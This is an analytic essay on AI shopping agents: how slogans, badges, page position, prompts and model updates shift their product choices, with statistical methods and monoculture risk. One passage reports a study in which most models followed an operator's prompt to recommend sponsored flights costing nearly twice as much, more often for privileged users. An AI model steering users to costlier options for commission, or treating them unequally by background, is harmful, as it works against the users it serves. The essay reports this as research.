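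When a model already picks the product with a badge or slogan nearly every time, percentage points also can't show whether a different slogan would be more persuasive, because its choice rate has little room to rise.

Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, avoided this limit by raising the price. They showed models two products with the same price, rating and specifications, but with one sentence added to one of the descriptions. They then raised that product's price in steps, up to 26% above the other's. The sentence's price equivalent is the premium at which the model picks the product with the added sentence half the time. The researchers read this estimate directly from the choices, without the conditional logit that the ACES figures need.

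The audit tested each sentence on six pairs of products at eight price levels, with 24 repetitions of each combination, for a total of 1,152 trials. The sentence appeared equally often on each product and in each position. The whole audit took 113,472 trials across seven models and two product categories, headphones and coffee machines.

At equal prices, GPT-4o always picked headphones with the line "Our best-selling model, chosen by over 10,000 customers", and nearly always picked headphones with a neutral factual sentence. But it stopped favoring headphones with the neutral sentence when they cost about 2% more, and those with the best-seller claim when they cost about 13% more. Six types of sentence won at least 95% of choices at equal prices, but the price premium that offset their effect ranged from 1.6% to 21.4%.

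A sentence that gets a product chosen more often can still be worth a smaller price premium, so choice rates can mislead a seller who wants to charge more. GPT-4o picked a product with "Only a few left in stock" 95% of the time at equal prices, but the sentence was worth a premium of only 1.6%. It picked a product that "9 out of 10 buyers keep" over one that "1 out of 10 buyers returns" 72% of the time, yet that wording was worth a premium of 22.3%.

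The table gives headphone price equivalents for the six models that Buecheler and colleagues consider suitable for comparison. The second column shows how often each model picked the more expensive of two identical products when the price gap was 10%.

| Model | Picked the dearer identical product | "Chosen by over 10,000 customers" | "Recommended by audio experts" | "Only a few left in stock" | "9 out of 10 buyers keep it" |
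|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1% | 12.9% | 19.8% | 1.6% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 35% | 10.4% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.6% |
| Claude Sonnet | 1% | 1.8% | 1.6% | 0% or less | 7.6% |
| Claude Haiku | 18% | 9.8% | 4.0% | 0% | 9.3% |
| Nova Micro | 44% | over 110% | 1.9% | 1.2% | over 110% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0% | 13.4% | 14.0% | 0% | 0% |

The low-stock claim made some models more likely to pick a product and others less likely. At equal prices, GPT-4o picked the product with the claim 95% of the time, while Claude Sonnet picked it 19% of the time.

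The price equivalents in the table depend on how strongly each model responds to price as well as to the claim. Nova Micro, a small Amazon model, kept choosing the product with the best-seller claim at more than double the price. But it also picked the more expensive of two identical products 44% of the time, so it barely responds to price, and its high figure doesn't show that the claim influenced it strongly. For Claude Sonnet, the expert recommendation was worth a price difference of only 1.6%. That low figure reflects a strong response to price, since at equal prices the recommendation attracted all six models, with choice rates from 75% to 100%.

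A price equivalent is an exchange rate between a feature and money. It is how much more a seller could charge for a product with that feature without losing selections. Researchers can compare this figure across models, but it does not show which model the feature influences most, because a high figure can mean either that the feature has a strong effect or that price has a weak one. The ACES data can't separate these two explanations either, since its price coefficients also depend on how noisy each model's choices are. The best remedy is to publish each model's response to price alone next to its price equivalents, as Buecheler and colleagues do.

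These figures are less precise than one would expect from the number of trials. For GPT-4o, the best-seller claim was worth from 10% to more than 26%, depending on the pair of headphones. Rewording the shopping request changed some of the larger premiums by up to about 8 percentage points. The reference model, GPT-4o, dates from 2024, so the figures may not describe the models in use in late 2026.

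### A position effect that looks like indifference

Buecheler and colleagues excluded one of their seven models, Llama-3.1-8B, from comparisons because it picked the first product in about 97% of trials. Each sentence appeared in first place half the time, so the model's choice rate for every sentence was near 50%. Its choices were almost completely predictable, but a researcher who looked only at the averages would conclude that it had no preference.

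GPT-4o also favored the first product, but less strongly. It picked that product in 56% of trials overall, and in about 65% when the added sentence had little effect. Its price equivalent for the low-stock claim was 6.1% when the product with the claim came first and 0.9% when it came second.

Alternating the positions is still the right design, because otherwise the position effect would distort the comparison between products. But the researcher should report results for each position as well as the average.

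In the two-product test, being first was worth a price premium of no more than 3.2% with the models that respond strongly to price. It was worth 14% with GPT-4o mini and more than 80% with Nova Micro and Llama-3.1-8B. The ACES top-row figures of 91% for GPT-4.1 and 113% for Claude Sonnet 4 are compatible with the low values because the pages were so different. Price was often the only visible difference between products in the two-product test, while ACES showed eight different products in a grid.

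### Changing the interface

If the differences between models came only from how they read screenshots, those differences should shrink when the models receive text. The ACES experiments with a text list, supplied in JSON (a standard data format), test this.

Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 had more similar position preferences in the list than on the grid. The models' coefficients imply that, if the products were identical, Claude would pick the first one in the list 30% of the time and GPT-4.1 would pick it 27% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Flash would pick the third most often, 22% of the time. Claude's preference declined steadily down the list, while GPT-4.1 also slightly favoured the third and fifth places.

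The penalty for a "Sponsored" badge varied more between models when they were given the products as JSON than as a web page. On the web page, a seller would have needed to cut its price by 8% to 14% to offset the badge. The JSON coefficients imply cuts of about 5% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 23% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 53% for GPT-4.1. Gemini's figure is indistinguishable from zero, partly because the researchers ran it only 100 times per category instead of 500.

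The platform's "Overall Pick" badge had a stronger effect on all three models in the list than on the web page. On the web page, the badge would raise a 10% chance of selection to 24% for Claude Sonnet 4, 20% for GPT-4.1 and 43% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. In the list, it would raise the same 10% chance to 58%, 56% and 73%, respectively.

The badge effects may be larger in the JSON interface because badges are harder to miss in text. In the example on a poster by Allouah and colleagues, every product has one line showing whether it is sponsored and another showing whether it is the overall pick. But the prompts also differed. With the web prompt, models had to explain their reasoning before choosing, while with the JSON prompt they had to give the product number first and a brief reason afterwards. The larger effects may come partly from choosing without reasoning first. A cleaner test would use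 the same order of reasoning and choice in both interfaces.

The format of product descriptions can affect results even when a test contains no images. Buecheler and colleagues also audited Jev, a model that returns a probability for each option instead of writing text. When they gave it the descriptions as structured data, the value of the best-seller claim rose from 2.0% to 10.8%.

### Changing the prompt

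The ACES researchers also tried two changes to the instructions in September 2025. One told the models not to let position influence them, and the other added the sentence "The user is price sensitive." The table gives the price equivalents implied by the September coefficients on the web page.

| Feature and model | Default prompt | Ignore position | Ignore position, user is price sensitive |
|---|---|---|---|
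| Top row: Claude Sonnet 4 | +105% | +80% | +11% |
| Top row: GPT-4.1 | +97% | +75% | +7% |
| Top row: Gemini 2.5 Flash | +40% | +23% | −3% |
| "Overall Pick": Claude Sonnet 4 | +79% | +48% | 0% |
| "Overall Pick": GPT-4.1 | +64% | +39% | +1% |
| "Overall Pick": Gemini 2.5 Flash | +205% | +107% | +4% |
| 0.1 stars: Claude Sonnet 4 | +32% | +39% | +4% |
| 0.1 stars: GPT-4.1 | +64% | +68% | +5% |
| 0.1 stars: Gemini 2.5 Flash | +34% | +34% | +2% |

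The value of the top row fell for all three models when they were told to ignore position, but it remained large, so a customer who gave that instruction would still get an agent whose choices depended heavily on the layout. The gap between Gemini 2.5 Flash and the other two also persisted. The researchers describe Claude Sonnet 4's change as statistically insignificant, although its top-row coefficient fell from 1.250 to 1.039, a difference of about three standard errors.

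The same instruction also weakened the effect of the "Overall Pick" badge, which has nothing to do with position. The likely cause is another sentence in the prompt, which told the models to judge products only on their "title/description, price, ratings, number of reviews and perhaps tags". The word "perhaps" may have led the models to discount the badges. An instruction meant to change the effect of one feature can alter the effect of another, so a comparison between models has to test every feature again whenever the prompt changes.

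### Whether stated preferences bring models closer

With the price-sensitive prompt, the models' price equivalents nearly converged. The top row's price equivalent ranged from −3% to 11% across models, compared with 40% to 105% without that prompt. The badge's price equivalent was also almost the same across models.

Some of this convergence is arithmetic, because the prompt made the price coefficients three to six times as large, and dividing by a larger number makes any price equivalent smaller. But the badge coefficient itself also fell to about zero for Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1, so these two models did put less weight on the badge.

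The choices also remained fairly random. If one of two otherwise identical listings cost 10% less, the coefficients for the price-sensitive prompt imply that Claude Sonnet 4 would choose it over the other about 64% of the time, Gemini 2.5 Flash 67% and GPT-4.1 73%. These estimates come from pages with eight different products, and the models would choose the cheaper listing much more often if price were the only difference on the page. Similar trade-offs don't guarantee that two models will buy the same product from the same page. A researcher would need to compare their choices page by page to find out.

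Price is also an easy preference to follow, because prices can be ranked. Users often ask for things that need more interpretation. Cherep and colleagues wrote user profiles that could help test how models handle such requests, and gave them to six of the models they studied. Some profiles made a feature more important ("The user is on a tight budget") and others made it less important ("The user is willing to pay more for a better product"). The second profile doesn't define "better", so each model has to interpret it, and the models' choices could differ as much as they did when no preference was given.

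Hints about the user can increase the differences between models' choices. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 23 models from seven families to recommend one of two flights. The system prompt (instructions from the company that runs an agent) suggested giving priority to certain airlines that paid commission. The sponsoring airline's flight cost nearly twice as much as the other. They chose the sponsors at random for each trial so that a preference for a particular airline wouldn't affect the result, and ran 100 trials for each combination of model, reasoning level and type of user.

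The user's request included details that suggested either a privileged or a disadvantaged background. On average, the models recommended the expensive flight 64% of the time to privileged users and 49% to disadvantaged users. DeepSeek-R1's rate was 62 percentage points higher for privileged users, while Claude 4.5 Opus's was 2 points higher.

A direct statement about price made the models' choices more alike in ACES, while indirect clues about wealth made them diverge in the flight study. The studies used different models and products, and the models in the flight study also had to weigh the company's interests against the user's. Even so, sellers can't assume that personalised agents will behave alike just because they know more about their users.

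### Direction and size

Sponsorship can also affect several developers' models in the same way in one setting and have the opposite effect in another. In ACES, a "Sponsored" badge on the listing made all three models less likely to choose the product. In the flight study, the operator suggested the sponsored flight, and 18 of the 23 models recommended it more than half the time despite its price. Wu and colleagues report average rates of 83% for Grok 4.1 Fast, 70% for Qwen-3 Next, 50% for GPT-5.1, 37% for Gemini 3 Pro and 28% for Claude 4.5 Opus. Sponsorship may therefore make an independent agent less likely to choose a product, but help the product when the agent's operator shares in the revenue.

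On an ordinary shop page, several product features seem to influence different developers' models in the same direction. Allouah and colleagues later found that Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview preferred products with lower prices, higher ratings, more reviews and the platform's endorsement, and were less likely to choose products with a "Sponsored" badge. The three earlier models had the same preferences. The effects of position differed among the newer models, as the effects of column had in the earlier results. Low-stock claims had little effect on some models and opposite effects on others.

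The sizes of the effects, however, differ between models. A seller that had tested only GPT-4.1 might raise a product's price by 67% after its rating rose by 0.1 stars, expecting agents to pick it as often as before. By the ACES estimates, if Gemini 2.5 Flash had picked that product 10% of the time, it would then pick it about 6% of the time.

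## Comparing successive releases of one model

The differences between GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash matter to a seller only while companies use those models. Developers replace their models every few months, and a company that runs a shopping agent can switch to a newer model without telling anyone.

A *snapshot* is one fixed, dated version of a model. An *alias* is a name whose underlying version the developer can change. A researcher who repeats a test a few months later could therefore be making any of three comparisons:

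- New release: the developer has published a new version under a new name, and the researcher switches to it.
- Silent change behind an alias: the researcher requests the same name as before, but the developer has pointed that name at a different version.
- Same snapshot, later date: the researcher requests the same dated version, so the model itself should be identical.

If choices change while the snapshot stays the same, the cause must be sampling noise or something outside the model, such as a change in how the provider resizes screenshots. The effect can look the same when a developer points an alias to a new snapshot. Researchers can tell these causes apart by running the alias and its original snapshot on the same days. If the two agree in March and differ in April, the developer has probably moved the alias. If both shift together, the cause is more likely to be the provider's servers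 or the test software.

### The Gemini 2.5 Flash update

Allouah and colleagues ran their first experiments on Gemini 2.5 Flash Preview, a pre-release trial version. While they were writing their paper, Google replaced the Preview with Gemini 2.5 Flash and marked it for withdrawal. The researchers then reran some of the experiments on the new version, with the same listings and shuffled positions.

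The most often chosen office lamp changed from a TORCHSTAR to a SUNMORY, and the most often chosen toilet paper from Cottonelle to Angel Soft. The paper calls such changes frequent but names only these two. The Fitbit Versa's share of choices fell by 25.1 percentage points, a Kenmore washing machine's by 25.6 and an MROCO mousepad's by 16.5. The Fitbit Versa's drop is larger than the 20-point gap between Claude Sonnet 4 and the other two developers' models on the Fitbit Inspire.

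These losses are too large to be sampling noise. The position estimates use 8,166 choices by the Preview and 3,933 by the official release, or roughly 1,000 and 500 per category. If the choice shares come from the same runs, the standard error of a difference between the two versions is at most 2.7 points, so even the mousepad's loss is about six standard errors.

The model also went from near indifference between the rows to a clear preference for the top one. In a reduced conditional logit, with only position and product effects in the score, the top-row coefficient went from −0.071 for the Preview to 0.586 for the release. With eight identical products, the top row's combined share would rise from 48% to 64%. Allouah and colleagues call this an inversion of the position bias, but the Preview's preference for the bottom row was tiny and only 2.3 standard errors from zero.

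The effect on a seller with a fixed place on the page would depend on that place. If all eight products were identical, the Preview would most often select the one in the third place of the bottom row, with about 17% of selections. The official release would select that product about 12% of the time, and would most often select the one in the third place of the top row, at 21%. Across all eight places, the total variation distance between the two versions due to position alone would be about 0.16.

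The change in position effects can't explain the lost choice shares, because the researchers shuffled the products in both tests. On a real page with a fixed order, the two changes would combine, so a Fitbit Versa in the bottom row would probably have lost even more.

The comparison also doesn't show why the Fitbit Versa lost so much. The new version may give more weight to price, or less to that brand, but the price and the brand never varied separately. To find out, the researchers would have needed to run both versions with randomised prices and ratings.

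### Three top-row coefficients for Gemini 2.5 Flash

The October 2025 version of the paper gives three different top-row coefficients for the official release of Gemini 2.5 Flash, all under the default prompt on the web page. They come from different runs or different formulas:

| Coefficient | Date of runs | Listings | Terms in the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.344 | Early August 2025 | Randomised prices, ratings, reviews and badges | Position, badges, price, rating, reviews, product |
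| 0.659 | Late September 2025 | Randomised in the same way | Same as above |
| 0.586 | Not stated | Probably unaltered | Position and product only |

The number of products in each estimate suggests that the 0.586 comes from unaltered listings. The estimates appear to leave out any product that a model never chose. In the August runs with randomised listings, an average of 6.4 of the eight products in each category remained, since models occasionally choose most products when randomisation makes them cheap and highly rated. Only about four remained in the runs behind the 0.586.

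The effect of the update is 0.657, the change from the Preview's −0.071 to 0.586, because those two estimates use the same formula. Comparing the Preview's figure with the 0.344 from August would give a change of only 0.415. The effect of time is the change from 0.344 to 0.659.

### The same models seven weeks later

The rise from 0.344 to 0.659 comes from the September repeat of the feature experiments, which showed no statistically significant drift for Claude Sonnet 4 or GPT-4.1. GPT-4.1's top-row coefficient went from 1.045 to 1.076 and its price coefficient from −1.612 to −1.586. Claude Sonnet 4's top-row coefficient rose by 0.026, with a margin of error of about ±0.13. This rules out a large drift in Claude's preference for the top row, but a small one, such as a real increase of 0.15, would still fit the results. A seller could offset an increase of that size with a price rise of about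 10%.

The tables list ten coefficients for each of the three models, which gives 30 comparisons between August and September. At the usual threshold of about two standard errors, one or two coefficients would seem to have changed by chance alone. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% false-alarm rate by the number of comparisons, which raises the threshold here to about 3.1 standard errors. Only the increase in Gemini 2.5 Flash's preference for the top row exceeds that threshold, at more than five standard errors. Its response to the "Overall Pick" badge also grew, from 1.897 to 2.183, but the difference is 2.8 standard errors and could be a false alarm.

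The cause of Gemini's change is unclear. The paper identifies the models by product name instead of dated snapshot, so Google could have changed the version behind the name, or something around an unchanged model could have changed. For the same reason, the developers of Claude and GPT-4.1 could have changed their models even though the measured preferences stayed about the same.

Gemini's drift also makes the effect of the update harder to measure. The top-row coefficient rose by 0.315 in seven weeks with no announced release, nearly half the 0.657 change between the Preview and the official version. The two figures come from different formulas, so the comparison is rough. Still, whatever caused the later drift may also have caused some of the change in position effects that the researchers attribute to the update.

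The re-run is little help in judging whether choice shares are stable over time, because the product effects aren't in the tables. The toilet paper a model chose most often could have changed between August and September while the model's published coefficients for price, ratings and position stayed the same.

### Tests with a right answer

Neither choice is wrong when a model switches from Cottonelle to Angel Soft, but the ACES tests whose listings are identical except for price or rating have a right answer. The agent should pick the cheapest or highest-rated listing. When one listing is better than the other seven, an agent that picked at random would fail 87.5% of the time. The table gives the failure rates for successive versions from each developer.

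| What differs between listings | Claude Sonnet 3.5 | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One is 1% cheaper | 63.7% | 21.0% | 0.5% | 25.8% | 9.3% | 2.8% | 1.0% |
| One is 5% cheaper | 36.8% | 6.5% | 1.8% | 5.6% | 1.3% | 0.5% | 0% |
| One is 10% cheaper | 32.5% | 1.2% | 0% | 6.8% | 1.2% | 1.2% | 0% |
| All prices vary slightly | 8.3% | 8.3% | 8.3% | 17.4% | 12.6% | 1.0% | 0.8% |
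| One is rated 0.1 stars higher | 57.3% | 6.7% | 28.7% | 71.7% | 15.1% | 0% | 0% |
| All ratings vary from 4.4 to 4.7 | 16.3% | 0% | 9.4% | 16.0% | 11.7% | 0% | 0% |

Allouah and colleagues conclude that upgrades reduce errors, although mistakes persist. This holds for the single discounts, which every newer version missed less often than its predecessor at all three discount sizes.

Claude's failure rate on the 0.1-star rating test fell from 57.3% to 6.7% and then rose to 28.7% across three successive versions. The rise is far larger than the standard errors, which are about one point. When all prices varied slightly, the failure rate was 8.3% in all three versions.

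The models' explanations suggest how a newer version could do worse. In some failed runs, the model described all the products as identical and missed the difference. In others, it noticed the better product but gave no reason for choosing another. In the rest, it noticed the difference but dismissed it, for example by calling the lower price a display error or a temporary discount, or by preferring the "standard" price. A version that reads the page more accurately should miss fewer differences, but it could dismiss more of them. The paper doesn't break these explanations down by version, so it is unclear which kind of mistake led to Claude's extra failures.

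A company that checks only accuracy before switching models could catch a problem like Claude's but would miss a shift in choice shares. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash both passed every 0.1-star test, but that is no evidence that they would choose the same lamp from eight different ones.

The accuracy gain measured for a new release can also depend on which earlier model the researcher picks for comparison. *The AI Consumer Index (ACE)* (2025), a separate benchmark of consumer tasks despite its similar name, gave Gemini 3 Pro a shopping score of 28.1%, which is 12.4 points above Gemini 2.5 Pro (15.7%) but 9.6 points above Gemini 2.5 Flash (18.5%). The researchers also used different settings, giving the older models the largest allowed budget of reasoning tokens and setting Gemini 3 Pro's reasoning to "High". A new release can change the available settings, so a researcher can't always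 hold them fixed.

### Pairing the old version with the new

The best design is to show both versions the same saved pages, as when comparing models from different developers, and run them on the same days. The researcher can also alternate which version goes first from page to page. Busy servers or a fault in the test software will then affect both versions about equally.

Using the same pages also allows a paired test. For product A, the researcher counts the pages on which only the old version chose A (b) and those on which only the new version did (c). With n pages and one run per version on each,

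change in share = (c − b) ÷ n

standard error = √(b + c − (b − c)² ÷ n) ÷ n

The change in A's share depends only on the pages where one version chose A and the other didn't. Suppose that on 1,000 pages both versions chose A 200 times, only the old version chose it 100 times and only the new version chose it 50 times. A's share fell from 30% to 25%, with a standard error of 1.2 points. Ignoring the pairing would give a standard error of 2.0 points.

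The choice between a paired and an unpaired test matters once the researcher corrects for the number of products. With eight products in each of eight categories, the Bonferroni threshold is about 3.4 standard errors. The five-point fall exceeds that threshold in the paired test, at 4.1 standard errors, but not in the unpaired test, at 2.5. The losses for the Fitbit Versa, the Kenmore and the MROCO would exceed it in both tests.

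Pairing helps this much only if the layout strongly affects what both versions choose. Layout accounts for an estimated 6% or so of the variance in Claude Sonnet 4's choice of any one product, as reported earlier. If layout affected both versions to that degree, pairing would reduce the standard error by about 3%. It would still prevent one version from getting easier or more favourable pages by chance.

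The Bonferroni method is strict, and with 64 products it will miss some real changes. A researcher can miss fewer by first running one permutation test per category on the total variation distance, which requires correcting for eight tests instead of 64, and then examining single products only in the categories that changed. The Benjamini–Hochberg method instead limits the expected fraction of false alarms among the products it flags, which suits a seller who is screening a large catalogue and can retest those products. Bonferroni is better for supporting a claim that one particular brand lost sales.

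Both versions should also run twice on each page. If the two versions agree with each other much less often than each version's own two runs agree, the update has changed what the model picks, even if each product's overall share of the choices looks similar.

### After the old version is withdrawn

Once a developer withdraws a version, nobody outside the company can run it again. A researcher who has saved only its choice shares can't test it on another category, try a different prompt or find out which feature caused a shift. Researchers can best prepare by running the old version, while it is still available, on pages with randomised prices, ratings and badges, and saving every page, prompt, setting and choice.

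The researcher also can no longer run both versions on the same days. If the old version's choices date from June and the new version's from September, the difference between them includes anything else that changed over the summer. The ACES comparison has this weakness, because the researchers tested the Preview first and reran the experiments after Google had replaced it.

An unchanged third model, such as an open model that the researcher has downloaded and kept, can partly make up for this. Suppose the old version chose product A in 40% of runs in June and the new version chose it in 28% in September, while the downloaded model went from 35% to 33% on the same pages. The downloaded model's fall suggests that about two of the 12 points came from a change in the test, such as how the software displays the page, and about ten from the update. This assumes that the change in the test affected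 both models equally. The comparison also can't separate out the effect of changes on the developer's own servers, which the downloaded model doesn't use.

The time available for such tests can be short. Epoch AI's list of models that set a new high on its capabilities index includes four from OpenAI, released on December 11, 2025, and February 5, March 5 and April 23, 2026, four to eight weeks apart. A seven-week study like the August–September re-run would probably have included at least one of those releases if it had taken place during that period.

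### How far the Gemini result generalises

All the models in the 2025 tests above now have successors. The three newer models in the December 2025 version of the ACES paper still responded to price, ratings, reviews and endorsements in the same direction as the older ones. Allouah and colleagues' poster shows the newer models' choices but does not compare them with the older models' choices.

Such a comparison would also mix a change of release with a change of model line. Claude Opus 4.5 belongs to a more expensive line than Claude Sonnet 4, and Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview to a more expensive line than Gemini 2.5 Flash, so any difference in choices within each pair could partly reflect the change of line. Comparing one Sonnet with the next, or one Flash with the next, would be a better test of an update.

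Two tests of later Gemini models do compare versions within a line, but they measure success at shopping tasks instead of choice shares. Valmianski's *Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite lost to 3.1 Flash-Lite* tested agents that search a shop's catalogue and found the newer model cost more and completed fewer tasks. Return Signals' *How good is Gemini 3.8 Flash at commerce?* (2026) reports no large improvement over Gemini 3.7 Flash, although the newer model needed fewer reasoning tokens for similar results. Both come from a company that sells customer-service agents to shops and tests models for its own use. They add to the evidence from Claude's ratings that a newer version isn't always a better shopper, but they don't show whether either update moved sales from one brand to another.

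The claim that updates redistribute demand therefore rests mainly on the change from Gemini 2.5 Flash Preview to Gemini 2.5 Flash, which Columbia Business School describes as "one documented case". The case is strong evidence that a large shift can happen, because the products stayed the same and the losses were many times larger than sampling noise, but it is weak evidence about how often such shifts happen. Even if this update had been picked at random from all updates, one shift in one update would be statistically compatible with a true rate anywhere from about one in 40 updates to all of them. The eight product categories don't narrow that range, since they all went through the same update.

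It is also unclear whether this update was typical. A preview is a trial version, so Google may have changed more before the official release than a developer would in a routine update. But both versions belonged to the same generation, and a move to a new generation could change choices more. The failure rates for Claude, GPT and Gemini make it likely that other updates also affect what agents buy, since most of the newer versions responded differently to small differences in price or rating. Sellers can't, however, use those rates to predict how much choice share a product would gain or lose with the next release.

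## Calculating the risk when many buyers use one model

The update from Gemini 2.5 Flash Preview to the official release reduced one fitness watch's choice share by about 25 percentage points. If 10,000 people had left the purchase to that model, and sales had followed choice shares, the watch's seller would have lost about 2,500 sales even though customers' own preferences hadn't changed.

People often call purchases like these correlated, which can mean two different things. *Concentration* means that all buyers' agents choose products with the same uneven probabilities, so a few products get most of the sales. A *common shock*, such as a model update, changes those probabilities for every buyer at once. A seller can plan around concentration as long as the probabilities stay the same, but a common shock makes sales hard to predict even with many customers.

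### The concentration index

The concentration index is the sum of the squared choice shares:

index = s₁² + s₂² + … + s₈²

The sum of the squared shares is also the chance that two independent runs pick the same product, because both runs pick product j with probability sⱼ × sⱼ. Competition authorities apply the same sum to companies' market shares and call it the Herfindahl–Hirschman index. With eight products, it ranges from 0.125, when each has an equal share, to 1, when one product gets every sale.

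Claude Sonnet 4 gave the Fitbit Inspire a 45% share, so its index for fitness watches is at least 0.246, the value if the other seven watches split the remaining 55% evenly. Dividing 1 by the index gives the number of equally popular products that would be just as concentrated, which is about four for an index of 0.246. For GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, with shares of about 25%, the lowest possible index is 0.143, equivalent to seven equally popular watches.

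An index calculated from a small number of runs, n, is too high by an average of (1 − true index) ÷ n. For example, an agent with no preference among eight products has a true index of 0.125, but tests of 50 runs each would give an average of about 0.143.

Shuffling pages has the opposite problem, because the index then understates how often buyers who see the same page buy the same thing. For example, if an agent choosing between two products picks A 90% of the time on one layout and 10% on the other, its index is 0.5. But two buyers who see the same layout would match 82% of the time.

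The index can also miss a common shock entirely. Suppose four of the eight watches each have 25% of sales before an update, and the other four each have 25% afterwards. The index is 0.25 both times, even though every sale has moved to a different watch.

### The variance of one product's sales

Let N buyers each buy one watch through agents that run the same model, and let P be watch A's choice share under the current release. While P stays fixed, the purchases are independent draws, so A's sales average N × P and have a variance of N × P × (1 − P). A new release changes P for all N buyers. By the law of total variance, the variation within a release and the variation between releases add up:

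variance of sales = N × E[P(1 − P)] + N² × Var(P)

E[P(1 − P)] is the average of P(1 − P) over releases, and Var(P) is the variance of A's share between releases. The second term contains N² because expected sales are N times P, and multiplying a quantity by N multiplies its variance by N².

With 10,000 buyers and a mean share of 25%, the variance is 10,000 × 0.25 × 0.75 = 1,875 if the share never changes, so the standard deviation is 43 sales. If model releases move the share with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the first term of the variance is 1,775 and the second is 10,000² × 0.1² = 1,000,000. The standard deviation is then about 1,000 sales, on an average of 2,500.

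Having more customers doesn't reduce this risk. With a million buyers and a fixed share, the standard deviation would be 433 sales, or about 0.2% of the average. If the share moves between releases, it would be about 100,000 sales, still 40% of the average. In this example, the second term exceeds the first once there are 18 buyers.

Even a weak correlation between buyers can have this effect. The correlation between two buyers' decisions to buy watch A is Var(P) ÷ [mean × (1 − mean)], which is 0.01 ÷ 0.1875, or about 0.05. At that correlation, the share of 10,000 customers who buy watch A is as unpredictable as it would be for 19 independent customers.

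The formula covers only how buyers divide their purchases among sellers. All 10,000 still buy a watch, so other sellers gain whatever A loses. The formula also assumes that prices and stock stay the same. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026) simulates a freight market where prices and capacity respond to the agents. In that market, whether an initial consensus lasts depends on the market's rules.

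### Spreading buyers over several models

If buyers use several models, a release by one developer moves only some of the sales. Suppose that A's share has the same mean and the same standard deviation σ under every model, that the shares of any two models have a correlation of ρ, and that a fraction wₖ of buyers use model k. Leaving out the small sampling term,

standard deviation of sales = N × σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ) × the sum of wₖ²)

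The sum of wₖ² is the concentration index again, applied this time to models. The table uses the same 10,000 buyers and 10 points.

| How buyers divide among models | Models' shifts are independent | Models' shifts correlate at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| All use one model | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 70%, 15% and 15% use three models | 731 | 876 |
| Equal thirds use three models | 577 | 816 |
| Equal tenths use ten models | 316 | 742 |

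If the models' shifts have a correlation of 0.5, adding more models soon does little to reduce the risk. Even with an unlimited number of models, the standard deviation would be 707 sales, because half of each model's variance comes from shifts that all the models share.

The 10 points and the correlation of 0.5 are assumptions. The 10 points are the typical distance between one release's share and the long-run average. The change from one release to the next would therefore be larger, with a standard deviation of 14 points if successive releases were unrelated. The Gemini update is not enough to confirm these figures, because it is a single update and the losses that Allouah and colleagues name are examples of large swings.

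To estimate the 10 points, a researcher would need choice shares for the same products under many successive releases, and would have to subtract the sampling variance. Even with ten releases, an estimate of 10 points would have a 95% range of about 7 to 18 if the shares followed a bell curve. To estimate the correlation, the researcher would compare how the shares of different developers' models change over the same periods. A measured correlation of 0.5 across ten such pairs of changes would be compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.9.

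### Why a more accurate shared algorithm can lower welfare

In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) define monoculture as many decision makers relying on the same algorithm. The term comes from farming, where one disease can destroy a whole region's crop if every field grows the same plant. Kleinberg and Raghavan show that a shared algorithm can lower the quality of decisions even when nothing unexpected happens, and even if it is more accurate than what it replaces.

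Their model is about hiring. In an invented example, two firms each want to hire one of three candidates, only one of whom is suitable. The firms choose in random order, and each takes its highest-ranked candidate still available. Each firm has its own recruiter, who ranks the suitable candidate first 60% of the time, second 20% and third 20%. A shared algorithm ranks that candidate first 70% of the time, second 15% and third 15%.

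If both firms use the algorithm, the firm that chooses first hires the suitable candidate 70% of the time. The other firm gets the algorithm's second choice, who is the suitable candidate 15% of the time. One of the two firms therefore hires the suitable candidate 85% of the time.

If both firms use their own recruiters, the firm that chooses first succeeds only 60% of the time. When it fails, the other firm's recruiter, judging separately, ranks the suitable candidate above the remaining unsuitable one 70% of the time. One of the firms therefore succeeds in 60% + 40% × 70% = 88% of cases.

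Each firm would still switch to the algorithm. If its rival uses the algorithm, a firm has a 42.5% chance of hiring the suitable candidate with the algorithm and a 40.5% chance with its own recruiter. If its rival uses a recruiter, the chances are 50.5% and 44%. Both firms therefore adopt the algorithm, and each has a 42.5% chance instead of the 44% it would have if both kept their recruiters.

Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, for any level of recruiter accuracy, some more accurate algorithm produces this trap if two conditions hold. First, when two equally accurate rankings disagree about the best candidate, each ranking's top choice must be better on average than its second choice. Second, a firm that chooses after its rival must do better when the rival's ranking is less accurate, because a less accurate rival leaves better candidates available.

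The proof starts with an algorithm that is only as accurate as a recruiter. A firm whose rival uses it would then do better with its own recruiter, because a separate judgement has value. The proof raises the algorithm's accuracy until the firm does equally well with either. At that point, the firm is worse off than when both firms used recruiters, because its rival is more accurate. If the algorithm improves slightly more, both firms strictly prefer it, and most of the loss remains.

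This loss arises because two firms can't hire the same person, but a shop with plenty of stock can sell the same watch to both buyers. With the percentages above, each buyer would get the suitable watch 70% of the time with the algorithm and 60% without it, so sharing the algorithm would help. The hiring argument applies to shopping only when one buyer's purchase leaves less for the next, as with used cars, rental flats or the last cheap seats on a flight.

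### Excluded sellers

A shared algorithm can also harm the people or products it ranks. Peng and Garg (2023), in *Monoculture in Matching Markets*, studied a job market with many firms and a fixed number of openings. If firms judge applicants separately, an applicant gets an offer when any firm's score for them passes the cutoff. As the number of firms grows, only the best applicants get jobs, as long as extreme scoring errors are rare enough. If all firms share one score, a single error can keep a good applicant out of every firm. However, the same number of people are hired, and those with offers can choose among all the firms, so applicants on average get jobs they like better.

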